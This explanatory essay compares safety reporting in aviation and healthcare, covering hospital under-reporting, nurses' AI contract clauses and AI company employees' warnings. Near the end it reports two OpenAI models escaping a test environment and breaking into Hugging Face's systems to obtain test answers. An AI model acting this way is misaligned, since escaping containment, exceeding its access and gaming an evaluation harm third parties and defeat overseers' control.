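The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs more than 150 medical facilities, copied the aviation reporting system most directly. In 2000 it brought in NASA to run the Patient Safety Reporting System. NASA's *What is the PSRS?* describes a procedure much like the one for pilots, including the name strip that NASA mailed back to the reporter. Federal law protected the reports from use in lawsuits. But the VA's staff had no equivalent of the FAA's waiver of fines and suspensions, which gives pilots a personal reason to file.

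Few people used the system. It received about 750 reports in six years and cost more than $11 million, or roughly $15,000 per report, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009). The VA's internal system had collected about 154,000 safety reports and close calls since 2000, plus more than 400,000 events, such as falls, that hospitals reviewed in batches.

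The director of the VA's patient safety centre defended the NASA system as a safety valve for people who would not otherwise report. That is a fair point, since the system may be worth having even if it is seldom used. The inspectors replied that staff could already use several hotlines, and suggested that the VA consider closing the system. A hotline is a poor substitute if it only takes complaints, but NASA's system also gave reporters little in return. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) compared eight federal systems and found that this one involved the least follow-up, although reporters got a confirmation by post.

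The VA seems to have dropped the system quietly, and it is unclear when. By 2020 the VA's *About the National Center for Patient Safety* described only the internal system. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* page still offers the service to any hospital that arranges it with NASA, but does not mention the VA.

### Patient safety organisations

In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress let hospitals choose among patient safety organisations rather than naming one trusted receiver for their reports. These organisations are private or public bodies that analyse reports and advise the hospitals that sent them. Insurers, regulators and accreditors are not eligible. Congress also legally protected these reports from forced release, a protection Comair's pilots lacked when a judge ordered the release of their reports.

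Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug. Her hospital collects her account of what happened and sends it to its patient safety organisation. Her account and the organisation's analysis are then privileged, so with limited exceptions the patient's lawyer cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or other original documents, so the patient can still prove the overdose from the chart. The Act does not waive any penalty for the overdose.

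The hospital and the patient safety organisation both read the report. The organisation may also send it to a national network of databases, where a contractor removes anything that could identify the people or the hospital before federal officials see it. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), concludes that the national part of the scheme has fallen short. Only 3 of the 44 organisations that worked with hospitals sent data to the network in 2022. The network received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organisation told the inspectors that it collected 500,000 annually.

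The health department also runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and some hospitals fear it will use the reports to punish them. State courts have disagreed about how much the privilege covers, and some state inspectors have asked hospitals for privileged material. Patient advocates worry instead that a hospital may report an event just to keep it from the patient's family. These concerns come from interviews with a handful of hospitals, organisations and experts, so how common either problem is remains unknown.

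The scheme has done better locally. In 2019 the HHS Office of Inspector General found that 80 per cent of hospitals working with such an organisation thought its feedback had helped prevent harm, though this was the hospitals' own judgement.

### How much harm goes unreported

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) gives the clearest measurement of how often hospital staff report harm to patients. The inspectors randomly sampled 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and doctors reviewed the suspicious cases, finding 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event.

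Hospitals answered inspectors' questions about 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them (14 per cent). Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports. Some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports in the two years before the inspectors asked, so the true share could be somewhat higher. The inspectors also counted harm that nobody could have prevented, so not every event involved a mistake.

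The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* later repeated the study for patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures.

| | Patients leaving in 2008 | Patients leaving in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful events hospitals answered about** | 293 | 266 |
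| **What the inspectors counted** | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| **Events hospitals captured** | 14% | 35% |
| **Events hospitals missed** | 86% | 49% |
| **Unclear** | None | 16% |
| **Captured events that hospitals investigated** | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |

The fall from 86 to 49 per cent may be progress, as Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) presents it, but it doesn't show that staff became more willing to report. In the later study, hospitals most often found the harm by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, neither of which depends on a nurse filling in a form. The share of Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only from 27 per cent in 2008 to 25 per cent in 2018.

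Nor do these figures show that nurses report less than pilots do. NASA's aviation reports give no rate to compare.

### Harm that staff do not recognise

Harm is harder to recognise in a hospital than in aviation, and this is the best-supported difference between the two. A pilot who levels off 1,000 feet too low can see the mistake on an instrument, but a patient who develops an infection was already ill and may have developed it even without a mistake.

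In the 2012 study, hospital administrators suggested why staff had not reported events. For 62 per cent of all events, they said staff had probably not thought the event needed reporting, for example because it was a known side effect or involved no obvious error. The other unreported events, 25 per cent of the total, were of kinds that staff usually did report. Even if staff had reported all of those, the reporting rate would have risen only to 38 per cent.

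Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment, and hospitals train their staff to report it. The inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, none of which had a list of the events that staff must report. A clear list could therefore help more than a stronger promise of confidentiality, at least for harm that staff see but regard as routine.

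### Fear of blame and the Vaught case

The administrators did not mention fear among their reasons, but they were guessing at other people's motives, and a nurse who was afraid of her managers was unlikely to tell them. The VA National Center for Patient Safety credits a non-punitive approach with a thirtyfold rise in reports, which suggests that fear had kept many people silent. The VA was also building a new safety programme and telling staff to use it, so the approach may explain only part of the rise.

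In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give 75-year-old Charlene Murphey the sedative Versed but gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died, and Vaught reported her mistake. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, for which she faced up to eight years in prison, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. In May a judge sentenced her to three years' probation, on terms that allow the charges to be removed from her record.

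Hundreds of people, many of them nurses, protested outside the court. Chief Healthcare Executive quotes two nurses' associations warning against "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes", and the hospitals' association also opposed prosecuting such errors (AHA, 2022). The prosecutors did have a case, because Vaught had missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. But the jury acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide, so it convicted her only of conduct that a just culture would have forgiven.

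The contrast with aviation is smaller than it looks. NASA's aviation system does not protect reports of accidents. The airline committees can accept a report of a fatal accident, as one did in El Paso, but their decisions bind only the airline and the FAA, so a pilot in Vaught's position would also have had no guarantee against local prosecution.

WPLN reports that the judge acknowledged that prison might discourage people from reporting their own errors. Nobody has shown how much the conviction itself discouraged reporting. The conviction cannot explain the under-reporting that the inspectors measured, because both of their samples predate it.

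### England's speak-up guardians

England gave health staff who were afraid to raise concerns someone to approach other than their manager. After the scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital in the late 2000s, the barrister Sir Robert Francis reviewed how the National Health Service (NHS) treated staff who raised concerns. His 2015 review described staff who kept quiet because they feared reprisals or thought nothing would change. He recommended that each organisation have a guardian whom staff could speak to in confidence, and that a national office support the guardians.

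*Every Voice Counts* (National Guardian's Office, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 guardians now work in the NHS and other healthcare organisations. They can take up concerns about bullying or a manager's refusal to act, so their role is closer to a whistleblowing channel than to a system for reporting near misses. They also work for the organisations whose conduct they may have to question, so the national office's outside support was important.

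In July 2025 Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of the many bodies responsible for patient safety recommended closing the national office. The government agreed, and NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) set the closure for the end of June 2026. The guardians remain, and the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard Contract* (2025) confirmed that the NHS would still require the role in 2026/27. NHS England, which runs the health service, took on the guardians' training and support. Employers got more responsibility, and oversight moved to the care regulator.

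A petition, *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office*, argues that the change threatens the guardians' independence. The worry is reasonable, because a guardian in dispute with an NHS employer must now seek support from the body that runs the NHS. It is too early to know whether staff will confide in guardians less often.

### Many employers and little feedback

American hospitals have no single regulator comparable to the FAA, and they may have to report the same event to several bodies in different ways. One patient safety organisation told the inspectors that its hospitals already sent data on falls to Medicare, but that the data were useless for learning how to prevent falls. Patient safety organisations also define harm differently from one another, so their figures are hard to combine.

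This explains why the United States learns little nationally from its hospitals' reports. It does not explain why a nurse files no report, since she normally reports only to her own hospital. England has had a national system since 2003. Under the National Reporting and Learning System, which Learn from Patient Safety Events had replaced by 2024, hospitals sent copies of staff reports to a central database, and national staff reviewed the most serious and issued warnings. But when Sari, Sheldon and colleagues reviewed patients' notes at one large English hospital in 2007, they found that its reporting system had recorded only about 5 per cent of the admissions in which a patient came to harm. Other English hospitals may have differed, but having a national database evidently did not lead this hospital's staff to report most cases of harm.

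Lack of feedback is a more plausible deterrent. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study, only 5 led to policy changes. In the later study, 11 of the 48 captured events with enough information led to improvements. The VA's patient safety centre rated 52 per cent of a sample of hospitals' corrective actions as "weaker" and only 23 per cent as "stronger".

Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, concludes that staff stay silent because they have learned that nothing changes. This goes further than the evidence, since the most common explanation in the later study was that staff did not consider the event to be harm, not that they were afraid to report it or thought reporting was futile. Still, hospitals that investigate so few of the events they know about would gain little from many more reports. Charles Billings, who helped set up NASA's aviation reporting system,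 made a similar point about medicine in 1998. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* quotes him as "not at all sure" that under-reporting was the critical problem.

### Whether it matters that the patient is the one hurt

There is only weak evidence that nurses have less reason than pilots to report mistakes, even though a pilot's mistake can kill the pilot and a nurse's usually harms only the patient. In two cases, how easily staff could recognise the harm mattered more than who suffered it. Surgeons in training often failed to report their own needle injuries, even though these put them at risk of infection. Nurses' patients were harmed by both falls and catheter infections, but staff reported all of the falls and almost none of the catheter problems.

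Physical risk to its members may matter more for what a profession does collectively, as it does for pilots. For anaesthetists, who put patients to sleep for surgery, legal risk took the place of physical risk.

### How anaesthetists made surgery safer

In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice insurance premiums in medicine. In 1985 their professional society helped found the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation and began to study insurers' files on settled or decided claims. Anaesthetists who read the files case by case found that the largest group of injuries came from breathing problems, such as a tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe, and that better monitoring could have prevented most of these injuries.

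The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national monitoring standards in 1986. It later required devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath, which can warn of trouble before the patient suffers brain damage. Anaesthetists' malpractice premiums fell, and *To Err Is Human* cited anaesthesia as a model because deaths had dropped from 1 in 5,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000.

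The improvement was probably real but smaller than that. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse estimated about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics, and argued that the lower death rate did not represent patients in general. New drugs and better training also helped, so the monitoring standards do not explain all of the improvement.

The main weakness of hospital reporting is that it depends on people volunteering mistakes. The claims files did not, but they left out most near misses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Confidential interviews filled part of that gap. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, had adapted a method from military aviation and asked anaesthetists to describe errors and equipment failures they had seen.

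Anaesthetists could also act on what they learned. They were a small profession, many of them bought their own insurance, and their society could set standards for their work without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Nurses file most hospital reports, but their employers usually carry the insurance and decide what to change.

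## Nurses and other professionals whose employers deploy AI

Employers also choose the AI tools that nurses and other professionals use. Nurses usually see the software's output as an alert on a patient's chart or a score beside the patient's name. About 65 per cent of American hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*.

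### What a nurse can see of a sepsis alert

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill a patient within days, and prompt antibiotics improve the odds of survival. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the chart. Staff get an alert when the risk score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

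In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's first version on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved a septic patient who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

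A ward nurse would soon have noticed the false alarms, since about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. The misses were much harder to notice because they produced no alert. She might remember a patient who deteriorated without one, but she could not tell that the system missed two in three sepsis cases. Researchers needed a whole hospital's records to establish that.

Nurses are better placed to notice an alert that comes too late, because a nurse who has just drawn blood to test for infection knows that the doctor already suspects it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how timing affects the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the septic patient higher 87 per cent of the time when they counted its scores from the whole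 stay. That fell to 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, little better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from charts that already reflected clinicians' suspicions.

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022, making it less dependent on antibiotic orders and adopting a more widely used definition of when sepsis begins. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but a good result at one hospital is now weaker evidence that the model will work well at another, because the two may be running differently trained versions.

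Nurses also know how patients describe their symptoms. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a Kaiser nurse and union leader, gave Local News Matters the example of a patient recovering from a heart attack who writes to ask for more nitroglycerin because of "some type of chest discomfort". Software that sorts messages might treat the request as a routine refill and send it to the pharmacy, whereas a nurse would see a possible emergency. Her example is hypothetical, but a hospital could easily test it before switching the software on.

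National Nurses United surveyed about 2,300 members in 2024. Healthcare Brew reports that 48 per cent said automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29 per cent said they could not override the software. The survey doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right, and nurses worried about AI were probably more likely to answer.

### Evidence that clinical AI helps patients

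Some alerts have done much better than Epic's first model. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed a sepsis alert called TREWS at five hospitals. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded, so the difference may partly reflect quieter wards or more obvious cases.

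Stronger evidence comes from a tool that relies on nurses' judgement. A nurse who is worried about a patient takes extra readings and writes more comments, often before the readings look abnormal. A system called CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue usual care. Over about 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was about 36 per cent lower in the units that used it. An effect that large needs to be replicated elsewhere, but random assignment makes other explanations much less likely.

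Resisting AI is therefore not always the safe choice. If a union had kept CONCERN off the wards, patients might have died as a result, whereas blocking Epic's first model would have spared its members thousands of useless alerts and lost them only a few useful ones.

Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI assistant called Sofiya in its heart catheterisation lab, and its chief digital officer describes AI as a tool to improve clinical decisions rather than replace them, according to Maher. A union leader there complained that nurses have to check Sofiya's work for mistakes. Checking a new tool is sensible, but the hospital should count the time nurses spend doing so before it claims any saving.

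### AI clauses in nurses' contracts

The best-documented agreement is between Kaiser Permanente, the hospital chain, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the 2025 talks, in which a group of managers and union representatives spent more than 150 hours on AI. The two sides disagreed most about when to involve staff. The unions wanted to take part from the start, when the employer decides what problem to solve. Managers doubted this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation chose their own technology.

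The agreement set up a national task force with five members from each side. Kaiser will tell it about planned AI systems that affect several regions, and it can discuss concerns and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will also suggest uses for AI. The task force resembles an airline's event review committee, but it has no regulator and only advises, while the airline committee decides what happens to each report.

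Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark. Kochan had presented the ideas behind it to both sides before the talks, so he is partly judging his own advice. In July 2026 they still listed launching the task force as a next step, and nobody can yet say whether it has changed a decision.

Other contracts are harder to judge because their unions have announced what the AI clauses are for but not how they work. On 26 October 2026 about 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract, less than two weeks after 99 per cent of those voting authorised a strike. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". That wording could cover anything from a duty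 to consult nurses to a ban on counting software as staff.

About 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike on 12 January 2026. In February, about 10,500 of them ratified contracts that contain safeguards against AI "for the first time", according to *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), a statement by their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian stayed on strike longer, reaching a tentative deal on 20 February that also had AI safeguards (Peltz, 2026), and 93 per cent voted for the final contract (AJMC, 2026). NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract* describes "model AI language" at four poorer hospitals, meant to ensure that patients always have a real nurse at the bedside.

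In 2024, nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, won what is probably the strongest clause. National Nurses United told Healthcare Brew that the clause prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval.

The table compares these contracts and another at Kaiser, as unions, reporters and researchers have described them. A dash means the description does not mention the point.

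| | Notice of new AI | Committee seat | Right to override | Job security | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaiser and the Alliance, 2025** | Yes | Five of ten seats | Only a principle that AI should complement clinical judgement | Help for staff whose work changes | Too early to tell |
| **Kaiser and the California Nurses Association** | Yes | — | — | — | Union says notice sometimes does not come |
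| **Allegheny General, 2026** | — | — | Aims to protect clinical judgement | Aims to protect staffing ratios | Too early to tell |
| **New York City, 2026** | — | — | — | A nurse at the bedside, at four hospitals | In dispute at Montefiore |
| **Mission Hospital, 2024** | Implied by the need for union approval | — | Union can block a tool | — | — |

Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, was soon in a dispute with the union. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* describes 12 nurses in a department that checks whether insurance will cover a patient's care. When they returned from the strike in February, they had to start using software from Datavant. They assumed it was there to clear a backlog, but they had to keep using it after the backlog was gone. In May they learned that Montefiore planned to cut their jobs, and in July it laid them off.

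Montefiore laid off 12 nurses who worked on insurance cases. Their union says the layoffs violated its contract, according to OECD's *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Montefiore denies replacing the nurses with Datavant, software it described to the Bronx Times as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Neither account mentions a ruling on the union's claim. A promise of a nurse at the bedside might not protect nurses who do insurance work.

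Nurses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston have struck but have not yet won an AI clause. Nearly 4,000 of them belong to the Massachusetts Nurses Association. When they voted in June 2026 to authorise a one-day strike, the union's complaints were about patient care, nurse retention and workforce stability (Massachusetts Nurses Association, *In Largest Nurse Strike Vote in MA History, Brigham Nurses Vote 99.6%*, 2026). After the strike, the hospital kept them out for five more days, and they returned on 13 July without a contract (GBH, 2026). AI became more prominent in September, when nurses from the hospital's parent company, Mass General Brigham, rallied outside an AI forum to demand investment in staff (Kuchno, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*, 2026).

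University staff have struggled to win as much as nurses. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects a union's proposed AI clause and reserves the university's right to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns in a joint committee, but the committee can only discuss them. Nurses may do better partly because hospitals need them at work every day, and because they can argue that patients are at risk.

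### The complaints of Kaiser's advice nurses

The California Nurses Association bargains separately for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, about 1,000 of whom advise patients by telephone from call centres. Seven current and former advice nurses described their work in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). They said that managers criticise nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes, and that software tries to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive. One nurse stayed on the line with a suicidal man for over an hour until the police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average call time for weeks.

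Kaiser says it does not use average call time to judge performance and that people oversee its tools. This conflicts with the nurses' account, and Kaiser would not discuss the details of its systems. The nurses cannot show that patients have been harmed, because they seldom learn what happens after a call. CalMatters, which owns The Markup, asked the state regulator for records in 2024 and found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. That is weak evidence of safety, since a patient who got too little advice may never know it.

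In the summer of 2024 Kaiser began testing software that rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients. Nurses signed a petition against it, and one said it "would grade us wrong all the time". The test ended that November, although managers told the union it might return. The union also says it stopped a trial that would have used cameras in place of the staff who sit with confused patients. That trial clearly had a bearing on safety, because a camera cannot stop a patient from climbing out of bed. But remote staff watching several patients might call for help quickly, and only a trial could compare remote monitoring with bedside staff.

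The contract requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes does not. The union has asked members to report any new tools they come across. A separate coalition of Kaiser unions runs a similar campaign called "see something, say something".

### Laws on overriding AI and on licensed roles

Contracts protect only nurses who have a union. Pa Vue, a Kaiser advice nurse who has sat in on performance meetings as a union representative, told The Markup that she had seen nurses receive lower scores for going against the software's recommendations. In July 2026 California's legislature was considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding an automated recommendation. The bill would also require healthcare employers to give staff a yearly list of their automated systems. Kaiser declined to share such a list with reporters.

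In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on AI at work, which would have made employers tell workers before using automated systems to promote or discipline them. Another earlier bill, opposed by Kaiser and other companies, failed for the third year running.

States have moved faster to reserve licensed roles for people. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but let therapists use it for administrative work. Since January 2026 Oregon has forbidden AI systems to use titles such as "registered nurse", and California has forbidden them to imply that a licensed professional is giving the care. California also requires insurers to have a doctor or another qualified professional make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

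The laws on titles prevent deception, but a hospital can still give a nurse's task to software under another name. None of these laws protects a nurse who ignores an alert they think is wrong.

### How much of the demand concerns safety

Nurses have a financial interest in limiting AI. Tech Policy Press reports that virtual nurses from Nvidia and Hippocratic AI cost $9 an hour to run, while registered nurses earn roughly $40. The California Federation of Labor Unions presents its 2026 package of AI bills mainly as a response to job loss and surveillance, according to GovTech.

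A demand is about more than protecting jobs if it would still make sense when every nurse's job was secure. A right to override software meets this test, because a wrong recommendation can hurt a patient however many nurses the hospital employs. So does a right to know which tools are in use. The Montefiore complaint is mostly about jobs, although NYSNA argues that the nurses also helped patients by challenging insurers' refusals to pay. Limits on scoring nurses' tone of voice mainly protect working conditions, with some benefit to patients' privacy.

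Some demands have little to do with jobs or patient safety. In August 2026 nurses protested nationwide to demand that hospitals cut ties with the data company Palantir, which their union considers a threat to democracy and human rights (National Nurses United's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* (2026)). A hospital manager who hears this demand alongside a complaint about a faulty alert may take the complaint less seriously.

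The unions' broadest claims are the hardest to test. National Nurses United says hands-on care "cannot and should not ever be automated". This position, like the pilots' demand for two people in every cockpit at all times, allows no exception based on trial results. In 2024 the California Nurses Association demanded that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed", according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. That would give nurses a veto even over tools that help patients. But union leaders also say they welcome technology that improves care, so they may be more flexible about a particular tool than their slogans suggest.

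The worry about lost skills has independent support. Joe-Ann Fergus, who leads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Truthdig that clinicians who use AI early in their careers risk never building up their own skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill loss among experienced doctors in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28 per cent of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22 per cent of the time afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. Mission's nurses saw why such skills matter while they were settling their contract in 2024, when Hurricane Helene cut the hospital's power for several days and staff had to keep charts on paper.

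Up to 2,400 mental health workers at Kaiser went on strike for a day in March 2026, openly citing risks both to patients and to their own jobs, according to Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies* (2026). They had some support from San Francisco officials, who questioned Kaiser, the largest health insurer for the city's employees, at a hearing described in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. The officials' own jobs were not at risk, although local politicians may have other reasons to side with a union.

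The contracts suggest that AI has mostly been a secondary issue in bargaining. In New York, the union listed it as one of eight gains, alongside pay, health benefits and protection from violence. At Allegheny General, staffing was a major issue and the contract included $35 million for wages. This fits Olson's by-product theory. Nurses would probably not have threatened a strike over AI alone, but a union already bargaining over pay can add a clause about it.

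### When the maker is a distant supplier

A nurse who finds a fault usually has no direct way to report it to the company that made the software. She can report to the hospital that an alert came too late or that a score does not fit her patient. But she normally cannot tell whether the cause is the model, the threshold her hospital chose or a recent update, or whether nurses elsewhere have the same problem. The supplier may be able to compare many hospitals, but it does not see the patients.

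The Therac-25's operator was also far from the manufacturer, but she and the hospital's physicist could repeat her keystrokes until the fault came back. Even a good sepsis model can miss some patients without malfunctioning, so one missed patient proves little. Somebody has to compare the number of misses with the total number of patients who had sepsis, as Wong and colleagues did. Nurses can report cases and notice patterns worth checking, but the hospital or the supplier holds the totals.

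As customers, hospitals could press AI suppliers for answers. Kochan and colleagues want Kaiser to tell suppliers that it wants solutions to problems its workers have identified, not just ready-made products. Kaiser, with 240,000 employees, can probably insist on that and on seeing test results, but a small hospital has much less bargaining power. Ouyang writes in *Stratospheric safety standards* that researchers have also proposed giving clinicians who report unsafe AI the kind of limited immunity that pilots have.

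## AI company employees who warn about safety

The people who build AI systems can notice faults in models that no customer has used, whereas hospital staff see a system only after a supplier has sold it. Employees of frontier AI companies have warned about such dangers in open letters, by resigning and by talking to outside evaluators, mostly with little legal protection.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

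In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints, asked AI companies for four commitments:

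- They would not forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other benefits already earned.
- They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

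The first request came from the experience of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members. A company hotline meets only part of the second request, since it does not reach a regulator or an independent body. Going to the board was also risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, sent directors a memo about protecting the company's models from spies. By his account, retold in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, HR gave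 him an official warning for sending it, and OpenAI later fired him.

California has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which meets part of the second request. Neither California's law nor the main federal bill would meet the fourth request, which was the boldest.

### The Hugging Face breach and "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI then let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood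 Research, examine its internal records.

On 28 July, soon after that disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

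The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening.

| | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
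| **Google and Google DeepMind** | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. The Google signatures include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, while the staff figure seems to cover only DeepMind, so the true share is probably lower. All three staff totals include salespeople and recruiters. Some of them signed, but researchers may well have signed at a higher rate. People who had not signed within a day may have disagreed, feared the consequences or not seen the statement.

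Some who did sign chose to stay anonymous, even though several of their own bosses had signed the statement. In a copy of the list that a programmer saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatures, almost a quarter, are anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some of these signers may have been avoiding online abuse rather than trouble at work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the wording far too soft. He objected to the opening promise of a "dramatically better future", comparing it to engineers praising a bridge for shortening commutes while disagreeing about whether it would collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it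 let people with different fears sign the same request. He has a point about the number of signatures, but the ambiguity also means that readers can learn little from the text about how great its signers think the danger is.

### What executives' signatures mean

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it as companies. An airline's chief executive, by contrast, seems unlikely to join the pilots' campaign for two-person cockpits.

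The executives' names on the warning are some evidence that the risk is real. Executives know what their unreleased models can do, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason not to tell the government that AI may escape human control. But it could also have less obvious reasons to give the warning. A leading company may welcome rules that hold its rivals to the same pace, and a warning about a product's power can also advertise the product.

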